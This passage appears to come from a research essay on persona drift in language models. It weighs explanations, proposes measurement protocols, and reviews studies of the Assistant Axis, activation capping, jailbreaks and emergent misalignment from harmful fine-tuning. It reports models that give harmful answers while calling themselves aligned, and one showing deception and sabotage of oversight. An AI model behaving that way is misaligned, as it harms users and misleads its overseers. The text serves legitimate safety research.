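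Branching from many points along a single run shows how the probability of each outcome changes as the text grows, which gives a second curve to compare with the projection. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues did this at every token of a GPT-3.5 reply in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). At each position, they also tried the likely alternatives to the chosen token and weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities. For one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the probability suddenly became concentrated on a wrong answer.

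To decide whether such a curve jumps, they fitted a model that divides it into straight segments, and required the data to favor at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9. A single segment can fit a steady slope, so a steady slope doesn't count as a jump. The method takes a lot of computation, since 30 continuations at each of 200 tokens come to 6,000, before counting those for alternative tokens. Branching once per sentence and then at every token near the largest change would take far less.

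If the projection declines smoothly and the outcome probability then jumps, the cause could be a steep response or a persona belief that one word resolved. Sampling several replies from just before the jump can help distinguish the two. Under a persona belief, each reply fits one of two complete characters, in the proportions the belief implies, and this should hold over a fairly wide range of projections. Under a steep response, mixed outcomes occur only in a narrow range.

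### Steering in small steps

Fine-grained steering measures the slope of the readout. The researcher varies the steering strength in small steps from one saved context and reads the log-odds of two answers directly from the logits. A shallow straight line is consistent with graded change, and a steep line or a jump is consistent with a steep response. The steps need to be smaller than the range over which the answer's probability rises. With a slope of 10, the probability goes from 10% to 90% within 0.44 units of steering strength, so steps of 0.1 put about four points in that range and steps of 1 could miss it.

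*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has controls worth copying, though its steering steps are coarse. It steered a Llama model at seven strengths from −12 to 12 and counted how often its replies to 50 test items went off course, for instance by turning into long lists of clarifying questions. The rates were 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. The unsteered rate of 40% was close to the 42% from the original evaluation. Llama was also one of the judges, but removing its votes changed no rate by more than 2 percentage points.

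The log-odds for the last six strengths are −3.2, −1.7, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1.8. The first strength has no finite log-odds because none of its 50 replies went off course, and the value for the second strength depends on only two that did. As with Pinto's prompts, each item might also have flipped abruptly at its own strength. Logits for individual items would avoid both problems.

A study exaggerates the slope if it picks the direction with the largest effect and reports that effect on the same prompts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose directions on one set of held-out data and measured them on another. It also excluded two layers where the reference direction didn't steer the model, because beating it there would mean nothing. A study of persona drift needs to take the same precautions, test random directions of equal length, and record the total probability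 of the two answers. It should also keep steering strengths in the range where the effect is still increasing.

The equation from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues fits both a steep response and a persona belief, so the researcher also has to sample and read full replies near the midpoint.

### Sweeping up and down

An up-and-down sweep tests for bistability. The researcher raises the steering strength or the pressure from the user in small steps, then lowers it in the same steps, letting the model write several replies at each one. One version of the test keeps all the generated text, while a second deletes it at each step and recomputes the stored attention results.

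Without the text, the two halves of the sweep have to match, so a gap means that something has leaked between steps.

When the text is kept, a gap shows that the past matters, but the gap may be only a delay. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026), researchers told vision-language models to adopt one personality and later to switch to another. After a switch to low openness, the models scored 2.3 on a questionnaire, compared with 1.0 when low openness was the only instruction. The earlier personality still had an effect, but that effect could fade with more turns. Birtwistle and colleagues let their simulated cells settle after every small change, and only the version with positive feedback then showed a gap. Researchers can approximate this settling in language models by repeating the sweep with two and four times as many replies per step. If the gap shrinks toward zero, it is a delay, and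 if it stays the same size, that is good evidence for bistability.

Because the context keeps growing, the same steering strength competes with more text on the way down than on the way up. This could produce a gap even if the order of the strengths didn't matter. Starting some runs at the highest strength and sweeping down first gives a comparison at equal context lengths.

Transplanting a model's text into a new prompt shows how much of the memory is in the text. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after a hint about the answer, removed the hint from the prompt, and sampled 100 continuations after each sentence. The model still favored the hinted answer, and this preference usually grew gradually as more text was transplanted. The same procedure would work for replies written under steering, and Liu's test with an unsteered Chinese opening was a simple version of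 it.

### Several traits in the same run

A persona is a bundle of traits, so a change of persona should affect several traits together. Suppose the human character and the usual assistant each appear in half of runs. A chatty tone and a claimed home town each appear in 95% of runs with the human character and 5% of runs with the assistant. Across all runs, both traits then appear in about 45%, neither appears in about 45%, and a chatty tone appears without a home town in about 5%.

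A correlation between the traits doesn't distinguish a persona mixture from a single continuous variable with a steep response, because the variable could also drive both traits. But the traits would probably have different thresholds on that variable. If the chatty tone appears once the variable passes 1 and the home town once it passes 3, a run where the variable is 2 has the tone without the home town. As the variable rises, the traits appear in a fixed order, with a long range where only one is present, which a persona mixture doesn't have.

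The researcher should test each trait in a separate branch from the same prefix. If the model states its home town and then answers a question about its job, the second answer may follow from the first. Separate branches avoid this, although a model that has not yet committed to a persona may pick a different one in each branch.

Measuring traits together can also reveal groups that no single trait shows. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the two-standard-deviation rule to several measurements. If two traits each separate the personas by 1.6 standard deviations, neither trait's histogram has two peaks. But if their noise is uncorrelated, the combined distance is √(1.6² + 1.6²) = 2.3, which is above the threshold of two, so a plot of both traits has two peaks. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, the distance falls to 1.8 and the plot has only one peak.

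Researchers can go wrong by assuming in advance which traits belong together. Weckauff and colleagues found harmful models that describe themselves as aligned. Anyone who expected every harmful persona to describe itself as harmful would mistake these models for a blend of two personas.

### Comparing models on simulated data

Researchers can fit a statistical model of each explanation to all the data and see which predicts new runs best, instead of reading each plot by eye. Before trusting the result, they should simulate data from every model, run the full comparison on each simulated set and count how often they select the model that generated the data. The simulations need the plateaus and noise of the real data, because the dispute over neurons showed that a detail such as a missing baseline can determine which model is selected.

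A common mistake is to assume that every run in a persona has the same rate of bad replies. Zhang and Martinez tested a two-group model that makes this kind of assumption about repeated judgments. In 42 settings, its 95% intervals for how often the judges wrongly accepted an answer never contained the value computed from human labels. With one extra parameter for variation within each group, the model's intervals contained the true values 90% of the time in the balanced half of the data. The extra parameter requires at least five answers per run instead of three.

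The comparison should also focus on features that the candidate explanations predict differently. For the cells, the presence of two groups did not help distinguish the three simulated pathways, because all of them produced it. The average of the "on" group was more useful. It rose with the dose in the early measurements, and only the gradual pathway reproduced this with realistic settings, although Birtwistle and colleagues found rare settings at which the others might too. For persona drift, the corresponding question is whether replies within the unwanted persona also become more extreme as the conversation goes on, or only more common.

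### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the projection captures the relevant variable and that the noise is small enough to see the difference.

| Test | Graded change | Steep response | Bistability | Persona mixture | Persona belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection in single runs, aligned on the change | Slope | Slope | Jump | Jump | Slope before the reply, jump within it |
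| Projections across runs, just before the reply | One moving peak | One moving peak | Two peaks near the switch | Two fixed peaks that change in height | One moving peak until runs commit |
| Many replies from one prefix | Similar blends | Nearly all alike, except near the threshold | Nearly all in the current state | Nearly all in the current persona | Both personas, in proportion to the belief |
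| Log-odds under steering, text fixed | Shallow slope | Steep slope or jump | Threshold depends on the earlier text | Threshold depends on the persona in the text | Straight line, but each reply is wholly one persona |
| Up-and-down sweep, text kept | Any gap closes with waiting | Any gap closes with waiting | Gap remains | Gap remains only if the personas are also stable states | Gap closes once new evidence outweighs old |
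| Up-and-down sweep, text removed | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Several traits | Each shifts a little | Each flips at its own threshold | Flip together | Flip together | Match within a reply, can differ between branches |
| Statistical model that should fit best | One shallow curve | One steep curve | Two states with different thresholds up and down | Two groups with changing shares | One changing probability that sets the shares |

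Only the sweep that keeps the text clearly separates bistability from persona mixture. Steep response and persona belief are hardest to tell apart near the threshold, where both produce mixed replies from a single prefix.

### A minimal protocol

The steps below are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The rough numbers assume a model whose activations the researcher can read and change.

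1. Plot every existing run separately, and make a histogram of the projections at each turn. Simulate gradual runs with the same noise and put them through the same analysis. This requires no new output from the model.
2. Take 20 saved contexts and read the log-odds at 41 steering strengths, once along the persona direction and once along a random one. This takes 1,640 passes through the network and no sampled text.
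3. Sample two replies from each of 50 saved prefixes, 100 replies in total. If the share with two bad replies is close to the square of the average rate, the runs differ little. Reading the replies then shows whether they are blends, which suggests graded change, or two distinct characters, which suggests a persona belief.
4. If the share is much higher, choose 20 prefixes with nearly equal projections and sample 50 replies from each, which makes 1,000. Use some of the branches to ask about other traits.
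5. If the prefixes have committed and the projection jumps in single runs, sweep the steering strength up and down with the text kept. Twenty runs with 21 stops and five replies per stop come to 2,100 replies, and repeating the sweep with twice the waiting time adds 4,200. A short sweep without the text checks for leaks.
6. Fit statistical models of the explanations that remain, and test the comparison on simulated data. This takes little computing but the most work from the researcher, and it is worth doing only if the earlier plots leave the answer unclear.

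## What the experiments on language models show

Studies of persona drift mostly report averages over many conversations and a few individual ones chosen as examples. Hardly any sampled many replies from one saved prefix or swept the conditions up and down. Their results can still count against some of the five explanations, sometimes in ways the researchers did not set out to test.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

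Lu and colleagues measured drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. To find their axis, they had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role. A higher projection on the axis means the model is closer to the default Assistant.

This preparation also produced many replies that blend the Assistant with a role. A judge sorted the replies into full role-play, no role-play, and partial role-play, in which the model still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's traits. Llama, for example, described itself as a large language model that was also an engineer. For each role, the researchers computed one vector for full and one for partial role-play if they had at least ten replies of that kind. The 275 roles yielded 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model, so at least 102 roles in every model had both vectors. A strict persona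 mixture, in which every reply belongs wholly to one character, can't explain partial role-play unless the blend counts as a character of its own.

For the drift curves, another language model played the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The average projection stayed in the Assistant's range for coding conversations and mostly did for writing. It fell much lower in those about emotions and AI, for all three models and with each of three simulated users. Because each curve averages 100 conversations, it would look the same if individual conversations had jumped at different turns.

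The paper plots individual conversations in only four case studies. One starts with the insider-trading jailbreak, so its projection is low from the beginning. In the other three, the projection declines as the replies get worse in stages. For example, Llama first says its purpose is to provide assistance, later claims never to have met anyone like this user, and finally encourages the user's wish to leave the world behind. This sequence fits gradual change better than a single flip. But the researchers picked these conversations to illustrate harm, each plotted point is an average over a whole reply, and the user's messages also escalated.

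That escalation matters because the projection may depend almost entirely on the latest message. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that capture their meaning, then used a regression to predict the projection of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only 10% of the variance in its change since the previous reply. The researchers concluded that the projection depends more on the latest message than on its previous value.

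A projection without any memory would produce a figure of about 10%. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variance in the projection and the rest is noise. The change since the previous reply then also depends on the previous message, which the regression left out. If the effects of neighboring messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message alone explains about 12% of the variance in the change.

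The high figures are harder to interpret because the regression covered all four subject areas. Messages about grief are easy to tell from messages about code, so a regression based only on the subject would predict much of the variance. A user's tenth message also responds to nine earlier replies, so it reflects some of that history. Researchers could separate the effect of the message from that of the history by putting the same final message after different histories. If the model is bistable, this message can leave it in either of two positions, depending on the history. In the insider-trading conversation, harmless questions eventually brought the projection back to the Assistant's range, which suggests that the history's effect was not permanent in that case.

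### How well the projection predicts harm

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low projection leads to harmful replies. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, recorded the projection of each reply, and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the projection and the rate of harmful replies had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. Farther out, the rate depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often.

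This is a rough version of the test that compares outcomes at equal projections, and the projection fails it. Distance from the Assistant seems to make harm possible without determining it, so a steep response to this projection alone can't explain the results. Harmful behavior could still respond steeply to a combination of variables, such as distance from the Assistant and malice. We can't infer how steep the response is from the rates, because each one averages over 440 different requests.

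To test whether the projection has a causal effect, the researchers prevented it from falling too low, a method they call activation capping. With *h* as the activation, *v* as the unit direction and *τ* as the lowest allowed projection, the rule is

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(projection − *τ*, 0)

The earlier activation (3, 0, 3) has a projection of 3 on (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). If *τ* is 4, the rule adds one unit of the direction, which gives about (3.67, 0.67, 3.33) and a projection of 4. If *τ* is 2, nothing changes. Unlike steering, capping changes an activation only when it is outside the normal range.

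The researchers applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with *τ* close to the Assistant's average projection. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores on four tests of ability stayed about the same. Capping also prevented the harmful replies in the four case studies when the researchers replayed them with the same user messages.

These results are strong evidence that low projections contribute to harm, but they don't distinguish between the five explanations, because all five predict less harm if the model stays in the Assistant's range. The researchers tried only four values of *τ*, and a finer series could have shown whether harm falls gradually or at a threshold. They also capped the replays from the start, so the model never wrote the earlier replies that might have kept it in another persona. Starting the cap halfway through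 a conversation would test whether those replies have that effect, much as releasing a steered model does.

### Sharp breaks in 26 dialogues

A small exploratory study of Llama 3.1 70B reported a much more sudden change. In 14 dialogues, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't". In 12 others, a user tried to get it to break its safety rules. All 12 safety dialogues and 9 of the 14 contraction dialogues ended in a violation. Of the 21 failures, 20 looked like sharp breaks, most often around turn 10.

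A first violation is always abrupt, since a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. The behavior in a dialogue can therefore seem to change suddenly even when the underlying probability rises gradually. Suppose the chance of a contraction starts at 2% and rises by 2 percentage points per turn. By turn 8, 53% of dialogues will have had their first contraction, although the chance of one in the eighth reply is only 16%.

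The recorded activations can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden, because the study recorded them only at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If a projection fell from 4 at turn 5 to 0 at turn 10 in five equal steps, the recording would show a single drop. The study also defined its direction as the difference between activations from compliant and non-compliant replies. Some of that difference reflects the wording of the replies, so the projection would tend to jump whenever the wording changed.

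The study found no rise in fluctuations before failures, which counts slightly against the idea that a bistable model slowly approaches a tipping point. A system that slowly approaches the loss of a stable state usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow. In the feedback model, a disturbance shrinks to 17% of its size per step while persona A is secure, but only to 90% or more near the point where that state disappears. If the random noise stays constant, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − slope²), where the slope is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. This value rises from about 1.03 at a slope of 0.17 to 5.3 at a slope of 0.9. However, six recordings per dialogue are too few to measure variance well, and a chance event that pushed the model out of a stable state would also give no warning.

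Activations from failed dialogues formed tighter clusters than those from successful ones, and the study presents this as a sign of an attractor. The three clusters contained 16, 4 and 1 dialogues, and only five dialogues succeeded, so the comparison uses very little data. Tight clusters also don't show that activations return to the cluster after a disturbance.

The claim of early warning is weak too. Activations at turn 5 correctly predicted whether the dialogue would eventually fail in 10 of the 14 contraction dialogues (71.4%), and the two best layers did so in 12 (85.7%). Always predicting failure would have been right in 9. Choosing the best two of 80 layers could easily account for the three additional correct predictions.

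### Average declines and short episodes

A much larger experiment, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), shows in detail the shape of an average decline. Four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns across six conditions. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54 at each of seven checkpoints.

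Without any reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared five curves, and the best fit was two straight segments that met at the second checkpoint. The score dropped by about 8 points before the bend and then by 2.4 points per checkpoint. The researchers had placed the bend there because reminders could take effect only afterward, so its position isn't evidence of a sudden event. A smooth logarithmic curve fit nearly as well.

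The average also drops fast and then gradually slows if each conversation has a constant chance of jumping, as in the earlier example. The spread at the middle checkpoints would help distinguish jumps from a gradual decline in every conversation. At the fourth checkpoint the average was about 15. The standard deviation there would be about 12 if each conversation were near either 27.5 or 7.6, and about 7 if they had all declined together. The reported standard deviations of 7.7 at the first checkpoint and 6.4 at the last don't help much, because even with jumps, nearly all conversations would be near the higher value at the first checkpoint and near the lower value at the last.

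In one condition, the model received its full persona description again as a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints, for a single reply each time. The average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep first one, but if the score fell by 8 points there, as in the control group, it still fell by an average of about 3.8 over the other two. On average, the persona came back a little after a reminder and then faded again. Under bistability, a strong enough reminder would have restored it for good. The pattern fits a graded decline or a persona belief better, though an average could hide some conversations that recovered fully and others that didn't respond. The final scores in this condition had a standard deviation of 10.4, which would fit such a split but could also reflect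 differences between the four models.

Changes in topic may also explain part of the decline. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described losing homework has little reason to describe it again. After receiving the symptom ratings, a monitoring model wrote more specific instructions, which cut the later rate of decline by 87%. As Leins and colleagues acknowledge, those instructions targeted the same symptoms the judges scored, so the improvement may not extend to the persona as a whole.

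*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to the branching test. It saves a long coding session at 12 positions and tests the model with 25 questions at each one. Among 23 models, average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so some models barely drifted. But the published trajectory averages over the 25 questions.

Labels for individual turns can reveal short episodes of drift that such an average hides. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions in which an assistant talked with older adults, and labeled each turn in which the assistant drifted from its role. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of drifting turns rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two thirds of the way through. Across all types of session, however, the 455 drifting turns fell into 214 separate episodes averaging just over two turns, and 289 sessions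 had no drifting turns, so the rising share need not mean that assistants slipped steadily out of their role.

In these episodes, drift continued into the next turn a little over half the time, while a turn without drift was followed by a drifting one only about 6% of the time. This pattern fits neither a slow slide nor a lasting switch. The carryover is similar in size to the stronger cases that Simhi and colleagues found in consecutive replies, and some of it probably arose because topics that encouraged drift lasted several turns. Because the labels are yes or no, they can't show whether the behavior built up gradually within an episode.

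### Harmful training and the cutoff problem

The remaining experiments vary a model's training rather than the length of a conversation. Most of them concern emergent misalignment, in which a model given narrow harmful training also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on insecure code.

In the usual test, a judge scores answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. By this test, 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, so most still passed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate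 depends jointly on both cutoffs.

A cutoff can make a gradual change look like a late one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the average alignment score and the share of misaligned answers at five steering strengths. Random directions of the same size left the average at about 95 and produced no misaligned answers. The last column of the table shows the largest drop in the average that the misaligned answers could have caused, calculated as if each had scored 0.

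| Steering strength | Average alignment | Drop below random directions | Answers flagged | Largest drop from flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 90.9 | 4.2 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 79.9 | 15.2 | 5.6% | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 61.5 | 33.3 | 19.8% | 18.8 |
| 0.30 | 38.8 | 55.9 | 45.4% | 43.0 |

At a strength of 0.20, the average had dropped by 15 points, but the flagged answers could account for at most 5 of them. The rest must have come mainly from answers that lost points without falling below the cutoff. The results are therefore consistent with graded change and can't be produced by a mixture of fully aligned and flagged answers.

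An intermediate score doesn't always mean that an answer is mildly harmful, though. Some studies, including *Position* (2026), compute each score as an average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge assigns equal probability to 10 and 90, the answer scores 50. Reading a sample of answers that scored between 30 and 80 would show whether they are mildly harmful or hard to classify.

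### Activations that move before behavior

An exploratory study reported that bad training data shifted models' activations at much lower doses than it took to change their behavior. Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad, and compared the activations at layer 12 with those of a model trained only on good advice. The distance reached 28% of its full value at a dose of 5% and 45% at 10%. Judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at 100% when the models were asked the original questions, and at 50% and above when an automated search had optimized the questions.

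The activation measure was cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. It registers any change in that angle, including changes caused by style or vocabulary, and even two models trained on the same good advice would differ somewhat. It also measures how far the activations have moved, but not which way. If full training moves the activations 10 units east, a model that has moved 2.8 units north has covered 28% of the distance without getting any closer to the misaligned model. Projecting each model's change onto the change at full dose would avoid this problem.

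The choice of scale also affects the shape of the curve. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so activations that have moved 28% of the full cosine distance have moved 53% of the full angle. A gap between an activation curve and a behavior curve on unrelated scales therefore doesn't show that behavior has a threshold.

Cutoffs probably explain only part of the delay. The automated search used a more sensitive criterion, the lowest dose at which two judges both scored an answer at least 10 points below the baseline. Before the search, the average prompt reached this point at a dose of about 91%, and even the best set of prompts it found averaged about 76%. Behavior still changed late by this measure, which fits a steep response but would also fit activation changes at low doses that are unrelated to harm.

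OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* avoids some of these problems because the feature it tracked, called "toxic persona", causes misalignment when researchers steer the model's activations along it. The researchers found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It was among the features that became more active after harmful training.

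They then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones. When 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% when they were insecure code. Increased activity in a feature that promotes misalignment is much better evidence of an early internal shift than a general measure of distance between activations.

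We would expect the early rise if the response is steep, but a persona belief could also produce it. If the feature's activity is proportional to the probability of a toxic persona, the model should give misaligned answers about a fifth as often as it eventually does when the feature has made a fifth of its full rise. A true rate of zero at that point would rule out a proportional relationship. If the feature tracks the log-odds instead, it can rise a long way while the persona remains too unlikely to appear in samples. The study scored answers to only 44 prompts and used a strict cutoff, so a measured rate of zero could also miss mild or rare misbehavior. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the main test with a raised toxic persona feature, but other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

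Vetter and colleagues have since found features with similar effects in their four open models. Steering along a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of their harmful training did, and steering against one lowered the rate in some misaligned models to about 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But Vetter and colleagues compared only fully trained models, so they didn't test whether the features rise before behavior changes. The features that had risen most were not the most effective for steering, so a monitor that tracks the largest change could follow a feature with little effect on behavior.

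The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different characters on the same prompt. One made grandiose claims to be worshipped, another laid down rules about gender, and the third called for collective mobilization. This suggests that the model has several harmful personas rather than a single "evil" one, so projecting activations onto any one direction could miss the others.

Other work suggests that the change can be abrupt during training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), earlier studies found that models learn misaligned directions within a narrow window of training steps, and that behavior changes well after the weight updates have peaked in size. An abrupt change during training is little evidence that a model will change abruptly during a conversation, because the weights are fixed once training stops and the finished model could still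 respond gradually to what users write.

Reversing the training is the equivalent of an up-and-down sweep. In OpenAI's experiment, 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each, reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. So if the misaligned state was stable at all, a little training was enough to end it. The number of examples can't be compared directly with the 6,000 in the original harmful training, because fewer than 6,000 might have been enough to cause the misalignment.

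*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on harmful data, then safe data, then harmful data again. The researchers noticed that their safe examples were much longer than the harmful ones. After they evened out this difference, they could misalign the realigned model again. They suggest that both misalignment and realignment may be brittle and depend on surface features of the data. Any test for hysteresis in training therefore needs safe and harmful examples that match in length and style.

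### Does training switch the whole persona?

If harmful training replaced the Assistant with one malicious character, the model's answers, self-descriptions and moral judgments should all change together. Weckauff and colleagues found that their harmful models didn't all describe themselves as misaligned. In 150 trials per model, they presented one description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI and asked which the model resembled more. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice never chose it.

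The models that called themselves aligned still gave harmful answers. The researchers asked 350 questions ten times each and kept the most harmful answer to each one. That answer was harmful for 65% of questions after training on insecure code, 97% after bad security advice and 92% after bad legal advice. Taking the worst of ten answers inflates these rates, as in the logistic example, where the alarm checked 20 replies. The same question could get a harmful answer in one run and a harmless one in another.

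A persona mixture with fixed shares can't explain this combination. If a malicious persona that admits to being misaligned appeared in even 5% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 150 runs would be less than 0.05%. The choice of persona would have to depend on the question, with the malicious one answering requests for advice and the aligned one answering questions about the model itself. A persona belief can vary this way because each question supplies new evidence about which character should answer.

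The model may instead be playing one malicious character that lies about itself. This would also explain why the model trained on insecure code picked out its own answer 97% of the time when the answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. This explanation fits less well with a separate questionnaire, on which the same three models rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1), compared with 0.04 before training. A consistent liar would have no reason to admit to being partly misaligned. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. The simplest reading is that harmful behavior and self-assessment can change separately, which is evidence against a wholesale switch.

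Some misalignment may not involve a malicious persona. *Position* reports a test of training on harmless but unusual preferences. Among coherent answers, 5.9% met the usual criteria for misalignment after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% did after training on scatological ones. These rates could come from a general weakening of safety training or from lost ability. Researchers therefore need to compare low rates of misalignment after harmful training with the rates after harmless training before attributing the misalignment to a new persona.

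In their questionnaire experiments, Costa and Vicente also compared models trained on insecure code with the original models playing toxic characters. The original models rated care and fairness as less important when they played these characters. Most models trained on insecure code still rated care, fairness and the other moral values highly when they answered as themselves. None of the toxic characters the researchers tried gave that pattern of answers. This is evidence against the idea that training simply replaced the Assistant with one of those characters, although an untested character might match.

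Several checks supported the study's main finding, that answers moved to the ends of the scale while repeated answers became less consistent. On a personality questionnaire, the share of extreme answers from GPT-4o rose from 30% to 60% after training on insecure code and fell to 27% after training on secure code. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge. GPT-4o also made no mistakes when it had to look up a number in a table and reply in the same format, so the extreme answers don't come from a failure to follow the instructions.

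The low temperature of 0.1 may make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose a model is choosing between ratings of 4 and 5, and the logit for 5 is 0.2 below the logit for 4. At this temperature, it answers 5 about 12% of the time. If training raises the logit for 5 by only 0.4, it answers 5 about 88% of the time. Small shifts on many questions could therefore push answers to the ends of the scale without any collapse of the personas. Training on secure code had a smaller effect at the same temperature, so the insecure code did change something more. The logits for all six ratings would show whether the model's preferences had become all-or-nothing or had only shifted slightly between nearly tied ratings.
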